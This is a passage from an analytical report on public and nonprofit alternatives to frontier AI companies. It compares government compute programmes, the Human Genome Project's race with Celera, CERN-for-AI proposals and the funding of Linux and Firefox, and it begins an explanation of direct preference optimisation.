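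### Public machines and a company's cluster

Several governments are now building more computing for AI, but on very different scales.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing government machines and passes on in-kind donations from companies, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. A federal task force had proposed a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years.

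The European Union has selected 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that offer chips and technical help to researchers and small companies. Their largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors would pay much of the cost, so nonprofits would probably compete with paying customers for computing time.

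Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, but its plans have changed before. *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer* (Hemmadi, 2024) noted that a new government had shelved an £800 million machine in Edinburgh. Ministers revived it the following June with £750 million.

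Canada's Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program offers up to C$890 million over seven years to build and run a new supercomputer. The law firm Torys explains in *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) that only universities, nonprofits and groups they lead could apply, with companies as partners. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and the winner must offer substantial service within 18 months of signing an agreement. The supercomputer will serve Canadian researchers in general, and its funding is separate from the money the government has promised to LawZero.

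The table compares these resources with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For the American and Canadian programmes, it shows how many chips could be rented continuously with the whole budget at $2 an hour each. For the last column, we assume that one team gets every chip for 90 days, at the rate in the first worked example.

| Resource | Chips | Share of OpenAI's chips | Share of a Grok 4-sized run in 90 days |
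|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Canada's programme | about 5,200 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 0.6% | 7% |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 15% |
| NAIRR, as proposed | about 25,000 | 1.5% | 15% |
| One planned European gigafactory | about 100,000 | 6% | 62% |

The gigafactory's chips may be newer and faster than an H100, which would raise its share. OpenAI's total has also grown since.

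No team will get a whole public machine for three months, but a tenth of JUPITER for a year is more realistic. That would provide 21 million GPU-hours, worth $42 million, which is more than twice what a repeat of Apertus would need. It would be enough for a group like EleutherAI to test data filtering on models far larger than any it has trained, or for LawZero to build a serious prototype of its Predictor.

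When its allocation ended, such a group would still have to win computing time again, on an aging machine. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a dollar will buy about seven times as much performance after five years. Companies keep adding new chips, whereas a government tends to buy one machine and use it until the next political decision. Jaggi wants countries to share their expensive chips, which would let a team move to whichever public machine was newest or least busy.

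## The Human Genome Project and proposals for a CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want governments to go beyond lending supercomputer time and build one large public laboratory for AI. Their usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but CERN has never had to compete with a company. The best-known precedent for public scientists racing a private rival is the Human Genome Project, which from 1998 competed with a company called Celera to read the full sequence of human DNA.

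### The public project

Sequencing human DNA means working out the order of its roughly 3 billion chemical units, called bases. The US Congress funded the project in 1990, with an estimated cost of $3 billion and a target date of 2005. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ*, it cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and finished more than two years early.

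The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page shows that annual American spending on the Human Genome Project rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003. The total was $3.7 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Only a small fraction of that money went to sequencing the human genome. Most went to other work, such as sequencing the genomes of mice and worms, developing new technology and studying the ethics of genetics.

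A charity, Britain's Wellcome Trust, was also one of the project's two main funders. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the trust and the US National Institutes of Health together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. The other funders included the US Department of Energy and agencies in Germany, France, Japan and later China.

### Celera's shortcut

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the whole human genome within three years. His partner was Perkin-Elmer, which made the newest sequencing machines. Celera's budget is usually estimated at around $300 million, about as much as the American government spent on its entire genome programme in 1998. Celera was therefore no richer than the public project, but it could spend all its money on one goal in one place. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman,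 2001) describes a factory-scale operation with 300 machines that read 175,000 fragments of DNA a day for nine months.

Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time. The public project first mapped the genome, divided it into large pieces whose positions it knew, and then broke up and read each piece. Celera skipped the mapping. Under its "whole-genome shotgun" method, it broke up all the DNA at once, read the fragments, and had computers join those whose ends overlapped. This was faster, but long repeated passages could make the software join the wrong fragments, and the public project's leaders had rejected the method because they doubted the quality of the sequence it would produce.

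Reading random fragments also leaves gaps. If the machines read each base c times on average, they miss about e^−c of the genome. Celera read 14.8 billion bases, about five times the length of the genome, so it would have missed about 0.7%, or 20 million bases. Extra data equal to three more readings of the genome would cut that to about 1 million. Celera got extra data for free by combining its own with the results the public project was putting online.

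The public funders responded within months by moving the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and planning a rough draft for 2001. They concentrated the work in five centres, and the Wellcome Trust greatly increased its funding. The American budget rose by only 4% in 1999 and by 30% between 1998 and 2001, so much of the acceleration came from new machines and better organisation.

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton, standing with Venter and the public project's leader, Francis Collins, at the White House, announced that both teams had draft sequences. The announcement presented the race as a tie, although neither draft was complete. The teams published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

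### Releasing the data every day

The public project had adopted its data-sharing rule at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996. Laboratories were to put any assembled stretch of at least 1,000 bases online, if possible within a day. Biologists normally waited until they published a paper to release data, which could take months or years.

The idea of releasing data daily came from John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had done this while sequencing a worm. Daily release let laboratories find each other's errors and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also kept the large centres from exploiting the data before anyone else could, and made it harder for others to patent genes. Some participants worried that unfinished data would be full of mistakes.

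Maxson Jones and colleagues found that agreement in Bermuda was weaker than the official reports suggested, and that the rule held largely because the main funders insisted on it. Germany had promised companies an early look at its data. In 1997 American officials wrote that a country with such restrictions was not really part of the project, and Germany dropped them for its human sequencing by the 1998 meeting. A public AI laboratory with several member states would probably need a funder with similar power to keep its models open.

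The rule did not require Celera to give anything back. Venter planned to release data every three months and defended the plan by saying that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). Critics questioned whether Celera's method would have worked without the public data. Istrail and colleagues (2004) responded in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* with a new assembly that left out the public draft and used Celera's fragments plus sequences from the ends of large DNA clones. The new assembly supports the method, but it came three years after the first draft and used improved software.

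### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera sold early access to its data. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Academics could see the data for free if they agreed not to redistribute it, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

The economist Heidi Williams used this two-year period to test whether such restrictions hold back later research. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compares 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with 2,851 genes that were public that year.

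| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The simple comparison exaggerates the effect because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank less, from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

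She therefore ran two further tests. The first followed the same genes over time and found that papers on a gene increased once it became public. The second compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. This comparison is fairer because earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups were soon drawing new papers at similar rates, but for years the genes released later had fewer known links to traits. The results were consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of about one year of research.

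Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Some of that work may have moved to other genes instead of disappearing. The study also leaves out any benefit from Celera's entry, which may have led to the entire sequence being completed a year or more earlier. The result may not apply to other kinds of ownership. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research.

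One possible reason for the difference is that researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could look at the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share it with her graduate students. Unclear licences for AI models could discourage researchers in the same way, so public laboratories have a reason to publish on simple terms.

### A race without a finish line

The genome had one correct sequence, apart from small differences between people, and a finished sequence stayed useful. Once the public version existed, Celera had little to sell except its own analysis and products. AI has no such end point, so if a public laboratory took two years to match today's best model, companies would by then be selling something better, and customers would have reason to keep paying for it.

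AI costs have also grown much faster than genome costs did. The US government's genome spending grew by about 13% a year, which legislators could plan for. If it had grown 3.5-fold a year, like the cost of the largest AI training runs, the 1993 budget alone would have equalled all the government's actual genome spending from 1990 to 2003.

The public project had eight years of maps, trained staff and steady funding when its rival, Celera, appeared. A new public AI laboratory, by contrast, would start years after its competitors. Those competitors could use whatever it published, as Celera did with the public project's data, without publishing their own methods.

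The genome race therefore supports the narrower claim that public money can prevent a company from controlling a resource that needs to be built only once, such as a dataset or a set of safety tests. It provides much less evidence about whether publicly funded projects can keep up with a product that companies replace every few months.

### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN in 1954, partly to stop physicists leaving for the United States. It now has about 25 member states, which together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (around €1.3 billion) a year, roughly in proportion to national income. Each state has one vote on the CERN Council, which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. Most of the scientists who use CERN work for universities and other institutes, which also help build and pay for its experiments.

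CERN's funding is stable because governments join by treaty. Members commit to at least seven years, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). That suits accelerators, because physicists use them for decades and no company is trying to build better ones. AI chips last about four years by the same plan's estimate, so a seven-year commitment would have to cover nearly two generations of chips.

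### The €30 billion plan

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is one of the most detailed plans for such a laboratory. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is €10 billion to €12 billion a year, eight or nine times what CERN's members pay each year.

The proposed founding members are the countries of the European Economic Area plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, with access to less sensitive work. Governments would choose the executive director and vote on major decisions, with votes partly weighted by contribution. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote. Two boards of independent experts would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and whether its models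 were safe to release.

Most research would take place in universities and companies across the member countries. Programme directors would each have a budget and serve for at most five to seven years, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency. Secret or very large projects would have permanent teams at a secure central site.

CFG's laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on foundational research, including understanding how models work internally and designing systems with provable limits. This would come to about €2.5 billion to €2.9 billion a year, at least ten times the roughly $250 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in 2025. Foundational research also covers ordinary reliability, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the laboratory could still become the world's largest funder of safety research.

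Its computing power would also have been impressive when CFG published the plan in early 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that buying and connecting about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs €400 million. At that price, €25 billion would buy about 310,000. Each chip combines two processors, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the total would equal roughly 1.6 million H100s, close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the laboratory would take up to three years to install them, while OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year.

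CFG argued that money mattered less than it used to. DeepSeek had just shown that a smaller company could produce a strong reasoning model, and progress was shifting from pretraining to post-training. That argument is much weaker now because post-training has also become very expensive. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel defend the cost on economic grounds, warning that Europe could otherwise miss the next technology boom. This may persuade finance ministers, but it also pushes the laboratory towards commercial products, which would put pressure on the quarter guaranteed for foundational research.

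### 10,000 chips for each laboratory

The ATOM Project, a much cheaper American proposal, aims for the best open models and leaves the overall frontier to companies. The campaign published its case in August 2025, with supporters including Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of Ai2. It calls for several US laboratories that train fully open models, and estimates that each needs at least 10,000 leading chips and a team of fifty to a few hundred people.

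The campaign gives no total cost, but it can be estimated from computing and staff. Running 10,000 H100s for a year takes 88 million GPU-hours, or $175 million at $2 an hour. A team of 150 paid $350,000 each would add about $53 million, bringing the cost of one laboratory to nearly $230 million a year. Three laboratories would cost about as much per year as renting chips at the same hourly rate for one training run the size of Grok 4's. Ai2's five-year award of $152 million would pay for one laboratory for eight months.

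| | CERN | CFG's laboratory | One ATOM laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | about €1.3 billion | €10 billion to €12 billion | about $230 million |
| Who would pay | Member states | The EU, member states and companies | Companies, charities and government |
| Main equipment | Accelerators that last decades | Data centres worth €25 billion | 10,000 or more chips |
| Access to results | Mostly open | Open until a model is too dangerous | Fully open |

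The ATOM Project explains that 10,000 chips let a team keep running experiments while a large model trains. It warns that dividing the same chips among many small projects would not produce a leading model. It objects to relying on shared public computing for the same reason, because such systems give many researchers a little time each. However, the 10,000-chip estimate describes the entry point in 2025, and the leading Chinese developers have since moved beyond it.

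The campaign's main purpose is to stop American researchers from depending on Chinese models. Safety plays little role in it, although safety researchers would benefit from a stronger model whose training data they could inspect.

### What governments have paid for

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, €20 billion of this is for the planned gigafactories. These would give researchers and companies chips, but they would not employ a single research team with a common mission.

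The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* called for a single pan-European research centre and argued that the Commission's projects fell far short of one. The Commission has also created RAISE, a body to help scientists use AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* suggests that RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI, but RAISE's present purpose is much narrower.

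As of December 2026, no group of governments appears to have funded a laboratory like the one CFG proposed. The closest equivalent is LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of CFG's plan, although LawZero would spend all of it on safety-first AI.

### Speed and salaries

International laboratories are usually slow to set up, and committees of governments are slow to decide. CFG therefore rejects CERN's legal form in favor of a "joint undertaking", a type of EU partnership that can include companies and non-EU countries. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Member governments would set strategy, while the director could hire staff and start projects without asking them.

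EuroHPC also shows that a CERN for AI could struggle to recruit. European auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff after falling short of its recruitment target in 2023. EuroHPC blamed the shortfall on its small administrative team and the difficulty of finding specialists. It had also adopted the EU's ordinary staff rules, which Petropoulos and colleagues say a CERN for AI must avoid.

The plan has enough money for competitive salaries. A thousand researchers at $350,000 each would cost $350 million a year, a small part of the €5 billion to €10 billion left in the budget after data centres. The political problem is harder, because governments would have to pay some public employees more than their ministers. Even with those salaries, a public laboratory could not offer shares.

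Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, thinks Europe should make better use of the computing infrastructure it already has. He told Research Professional News that EuroHPC was already a solid foundation (*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025). CFG argues that the EU's existing AI factories are too small and lack a common research strategy. Koski's approach is better for training many models the size of Apertus, while CFG's is better for training one very large model. Nearly two years after CFG published its plan, Koski's approach has the advantage of using machines that already exist.

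### Open science and secret models

The Human Genome Project could publish everything because a DNA sequence is not very dangerous. A capable AI model might help people write malicious software or make biological weapons, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public.

CFG proposes restricting access in stages. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models. If a model were too dangerous to publish, trusted companies could license its weights and run it for customers. The laboratory would keep the most dangerous models in-house and sell access to them itself. Staff and partners would need higher security clearance for more sensitive projects.

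This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but the laboratory would become less open as it became more competitive. At the final stage it would look much like an AI company, with secret models and paying customers, except that governments would control it and outside experts could audit it. OpenAI's founders also expected to share less as they got closer to powerful AI, and their nonprofit board had difficulty keeping control once the technology was valuable. Governments would be harder to push aside than a charity's directors, but they might have military reasons to keep a model secret, even from other members.

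### Another competitor

The genome race shows that a new competitor can make an existing one hurry. Celera's arrival led the public project to bring its deadline forward by two years and to accept a rougher draft first. Faster sequencing did little harm, but if companies responded to a public AI laboratory by cutting short their safety testing, the laboratory could make everyone less safe even if its own models were excellent.

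CFG wants its laboratory to be able to advance the most capable AI systems one day, so the concern is fair. It responds that a public body with strict rules for releasing models would set an example and start a "race to the top". Companies might copy a safety method that had worked on a large public model, since it would cost them little. But they would be free to ignore the example, and customers may still choose the more capable product.

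How much a public laboratory would speed up the race depends mainly on how close it got to the leaders. Companies already compete with each other and with Chinese developers only a few months behind, so a European laboratory two years behind would add little pressure. One that caught up would add much more, especially if it published its weights for every other developer to build on. Even a plan for a laboratory could speed up the race, because it gives other governments a reason to fund their own. Both CFG and the ATOM Project appeal to this national rivalry when they ask for money.

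In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more radical proposal to end the race by allowing only one organisation, a Multinational AGI Consortium, to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium's laboratory would have no competitors pressing it to hurry, but the ban would need the support of both the United States and China, and no outside body would check errors or abuses of power inside the laboratory.

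A public laboratory could reduce the risk without a global ban by giving up the goal of leading. It could train models a year or two behind the frontier, test safety methods on them, and publish the methods even when it kept the weights private. This would cost less than CFG's plan and put less pressure on companies. But the laboratory could not study dangers that appear only in the newest models unless companies gave it access.

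## Linux and Firefox: open-source rivals to commercial software

Linux and Firefox are open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. Both competed with Microsoft without the kind of government money that paid for the Human Genome Project. Linux, an operating system, runs most of the world's servers, and hundreds of companies help improve it. Firefox, a web browser from the nonprofit Mozilla, reached about 30% of browser use in 2009 but has since fallen below 4%. Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, whose own browser overtook Firefox.

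### Who pays for Linux

Linus Torvalds, then a student in Finland, released the first Linux kernel in 1991. A kernel is the core of an operating system and divides the processor, memory and devices among programs. Companies could run Linux for free on cheap computers, while Microsoft and most Unix vendors charged for their systems. As Linux spread, companies that sold other things had a reason to improve it. IBM planned to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, because customers who saved money on the operating system could spend more on IBM's machines and services. By 2016, thousands of developers at hundreds of companies were maintaining the kernel, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*.

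In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Jonathan Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the Linux kernel version released in February 2026. The developers worked for at least 227 employers, none of which contributed more than about a ninth of the changes.

| Employer | Share of changes | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | Processors |
| Google | 7.7% | Advertising, cloud services, Android phones |
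| Red Hat | 5.8% | Linux support for businesses |
| Renesas | 5.2% | Chips for cars and factories |
| AMD | 4.3% | Processors |
| No employer | 3.9% | |
| Unknown | 9.8% | |

Paid developers therefore made at least 86% of the changes. Intel pays its engineers to work on Linux because few customers would buy a server chip that could not run Linux. Companies also pay for work that benefits everyone. Meta's staff, for example, wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the maintainer approvals for other people's work.

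The kernel's licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms, so a phone maker that improves Linux cannot keep its improvements secret. A company that runs a modified version only on its own servers is exempt, but it still has a practical reason to share. The kernel gets about 14,000 changes every ten weeks, and someone has to adapt any private modification to each new version. Once a modification is part of the shared kernel, developers who change the code around it normally update it too.

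Nobody publishes what all this work costs. If 500 of the 2,141 developers worked on the kernel full time at $250,000 each, their employers would spend $125 million a year, less than a fifth of the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's. The nonprofit Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds, spends far less on the kernel. Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project* reports that the foundation took in about $311 million in 2025, including $133 million in memberships and donations, and allocated $8.4 million to the kernel. The foundation also supports many other projects, and its role is mainly to give competitors a neutral place to work together.

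### How Firefox challenged Microsoft

In the 1990s Microsoft defeated the Netscape browser by including its own, Internet Explorer, with Windows. Netscape published its code in 1998, and volunteers and staff developed it under the name Mozilla. In 2003 Netscape's owner, AOL, helped turn the project into a nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation, and promised it $2 million.

Mozilla released Firefox on 9 November 2004, when Internet Explorer had about 90% of the market. People downloaded it 100 million times in its first year, according to Statista's *Chrome Beats Firefox in Battle for No. 2*. Firefox gained users more easily because Microsoft had not released a major new version of Internet Explorer since 2001. Firefox let people open several pages in tabs, blocked pop-up advertisements and supported third-party extensions. It also worked with existing websites, so people could switch without waiting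 for new ones.

Fortune (2008) reported that Firefox passed 20% of browser use in November 2008, and Search Engine Journal puts its 2009 share at 30%. Google launched Chrome in 2008 and advertised it on its search page. Chrome overtook Firefox worldwide in November 2011, according to Dawn.

Phones then made Firefox's position much worse, because they came with a browser from Apple or Google. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Firefox 7.4% of human web traffic on desktop computers, 0.66% on mobile devices, and 3.65% overall. Other trackers, which count differently, put its share lower. Mozilla had beaten a neglected product on computers where people could easily install another browser, but it did much worse against a rival that kept improving its browser and controlled the way many people got one.

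### What outlasted Firefox's popularity

In 2004 many websites worked properly only in Internet Explorer. Once a fifth of visitors used other browsers, website owners had a strong reason to follow common standards. Mozilla engineers also helped write those standards, joining others from Apple and Opera in 2004 to extend HTML, the language of web pages. Their work became the basis of HTML5. Microsoft resumed serious work on its browser and in 2006 released Internet Explorer 7, with the tabs that Firefox had made popular.

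Some of Mozilla's later inventions spread even as Firefox declined. One of its experiments led to WebAssembly, which lets browsers run demanding programs at close to full speed. Mozilla also helped found Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypting their traffic.

The programming language Rust may matter more than Linux or Firefox. Most of the Linux kernel is written in C, which lets a program keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers can exploit such mistakes to take control of a computer. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects most code that could use memory this way. A Mozilla employee started Rust as a personal project, and Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009 because it wanted a safer and faster browser engine.

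Mozilla could not afford to keep supporting Rust at the same level. In 2020 it cut about 250 jobs, including those of many people working on Rust and the experimental engine written in it. The next year Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft joined Mozilla in setting up a foundation to support the language, which no longer depends on Firefox's popularity. Rust is also used in Linux. An editor at the news site LWN, commenting on Corbet's figures, counted about 89,000 lines of it in Linux 6.19, up from 23,000 two versions earlier. Much of the increase came from one imported library, and the kernel still had 19 million lines of C.

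### Living on Google's payments

The Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. In 2023 the corporation and other Mozilla businesses paid the foundation $18.6 million in royalties, more than twice the $7.8 million it received in donations and grants, according to Mozilla. Because the corporation has no outside investors, Mozilla avoided the loss of control that OpenAI's nonprofit suffered, but it became dependent on a customer.

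Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that about 90% of Mozilla's revenue came from Firefox and about 85% of that from Google, as PYMNTS reported. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

He was testifying in an antitrust case that the US government and a group of states had brought against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through exclusive agreements with companies such as Apple and Mozilla. The government then asked Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's payments for distributing its search engine, which totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. On 2 September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declined to impose the ban.

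Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market, but he thought it would leave browser makers with two bad options. They could keep Google as the default without being paid, in which case Google would keep its users and save billions. Or they could choose another search engine, which would probably pay less because it no longer had to outbid Google. Some users would then switch back to Google. Muhlheim had warned that lower payments could start a "downward spiral" and put Firefox out of business.

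Mozilla can therefore keep taking the money, but on less secure terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Google may not require exclusivity in return for its payments and that the agreements may last no more than a year. Mozilla is now freer to offer other search engines and AI services, but it has to renew its main source of income every year. Mehta also said he was willing to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

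The government has asked an appeals court to overturn the judge's decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that he should first have decided whether competition could recover without a ban. If it could not, the brief contends, financial harm to companies like Mozilla did not justify refusing one. Mozilla told the same court that it might have to leave the browser market if the payments stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the government jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

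Mozilla is in an awkward position because it set out to give people an alternative to a monopolist and now defends payments that Eugene Kimmelman, a critic of the ruling, considers central to Google's monopoly. Google also draws on Mozilla's testimony in its appeal. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, complains that the court discounted Mozilla's statement that it chose Google for its quality.

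Mozilla's argument still has some merit. Its *Defending an open web* describes Gecko, the software Firefox uses to display pages, as the only independent browser engine left. Without Gecko, Google and Apple would have much more power over how the web works.

A safety group that sold its guardrail mainly to one AI company could be in a similar position. Even with no outside owner, it might lose most of its income if regulators restricted that company. Nonprofits whose donors hold AI shares have a related problem, but a group with many donors can replace one of them more easily than Mozilla can replace Google.

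### Why a training run is different

When an Intel engineer adds support for a new chip to Linux, Intel benefits whatever other companies do. Much of Linux grew out of decisions like this. A company that helps pay for a large training run gets no such private benefit. If the 227 employers that Corbet counted split the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's, each would pay only about $3 million. But they would have to pay before the model existed, and a company that refused could still download the weights if the group published them. Governments can solve this problem with taxes and treaties, as they did for CERN, but a group of companies would need enough members to pay voluntarily.

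Linux developers can also check each other's work in small pieces. They averaged about seven changes each in version 6.19, and maintainers could test or reject each change separately. Reviewers cannot check a model's parameters this way, because they cannot tell from one altered number how the model's behavior will change.

Teams cannot usually combine separately trained models by averaging their parameters either. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to cats and the second to dogs, and the reverse is true in another network. Averaging the networks produces two units that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs. Merging works better when both models start from the same trained parameters, which is how Ai2 could merge two midtraining runs for Olmo 3. Even then, improvements can cancel out. If one team's training raises a parameter by 0.4 and the other's lowers it by 0.4, averaging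 returns it to its starting value.

Volunteers could instead share one training run over the internet, but their chips would have to exchange a lot of data. At two bytes per parameter, a full update to a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 megabits per second would take more than four hours, and a large run makes hundreds of thousands of updates. Newer methods compress the updates and exchange them less often. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries, but its contributors supplied data-centre chips rather than home computers.

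Free software is also cheap to give away. Mozilla paid very little for each extra copy of Firefox, which ran on the user's own computer. Suppose a nonprofit gave 100 million people free access to a chatbot with 100 billion active parameters, and each person received 5,000 tokens a day. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the service would need

10^8 × 5,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP a day

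At the rate and price in the first worked example, that would cost about $51 million a year, four times as much as training the model. The real cost would probably be higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. If the nonprofit published the weights instead, users would pay to run the model, but most people do not own a computer that could run it.

Work on Linux also keeps its value longer than work on an AI model. Each new version of Linux changes only a few per cent of the code, whereas developers who want a much better base model usually start again from random parameters. They can sometimes continue training an old model, as the Swiss team did for Apertus 1.5, but the old design limits what they can change.

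### The parts of AI that companies share

The software for training models is the closest equivalent to Linux. Meta created PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, and in 2022 moved it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its board. These companies have much the same motives as those that work on the Linux kernel. AMD, for example, needs PyTorch to run well on its chips. Any engineer can also test a small improvement to PyTorch without training a frontier model.

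Competing laboratories now share some of the software used with their models too. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Both companies benefit if more tools work with their models, and neither has to reveal its training methods.

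Training data also comes in separate pieces, so people can add or remove one document without affecting the others. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has received donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, maintains a web archive that many developers use. Companies share much less of the data they clean and select, which leaves most of that work to groups such as EleutherAI and Ai2.

Evaluations are easy to build together. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for testing models, and outside developers contribute to it. Companies also develop tests jointly through MLCommons, an industry consortium whose benchmarks cover chip speed and chatbot safety. But developers can train on published questions, so someone has to keep some of the questions secret, and a nonprofit that sells no models is well placed to do so.

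Small models are cheap enough for many groups to train, but improvements do not automatically return to the original as they often do in Linux. If someone retrains Apertus to be better at medical questions, the Swiss team would need the training data and method to add that improvement to its own model. It would also have to run the training again and check that nothing else had got worse.

A guardrail could suit this kind of shared development better than a general assistant. Many companies that use AI agents do not sell guardrails, so they would lose little by sharing one, and each could contribute examples of the harmful actions it most wants to prevent. A nonprofit could collect these examples and periodically retrain the guardrail on them. But attackers could download the guardrail and test attacks on it until one got through. Attackers can study Linux too, but a developer can often fix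 a flaw there by changing a few lines. The nonprofit would have to retrain its guardrail, which might introduce different mistakes.

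## METR and direct preference optimisation: influence without a large model

Companies adopt shared software such as PyTorch because it is immediately useful. Training methods and ways of measuring models can spread for the same reason, and a small group can develop them without training a large model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train a model on people's preferences that takes little computing power, and several companies soon used it in released models. In 2025, the nonprofit METR published a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and its chart became one of the best known in AI.

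### The older way to learn from preferences

The Stanford researchers wanted to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the most successful way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. Developers use those choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

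probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, people choose each of them half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, they choose it 88% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure is often unstable, and it is expensive because developers must train more than one large network and generate text throughout.

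### Removing the reward model

The last stage has an exact mathematical solution, which researchers already knew. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. The model that best balances reward against the penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating it requires summing over every possible answer, which made the formula hard to use.

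Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward:

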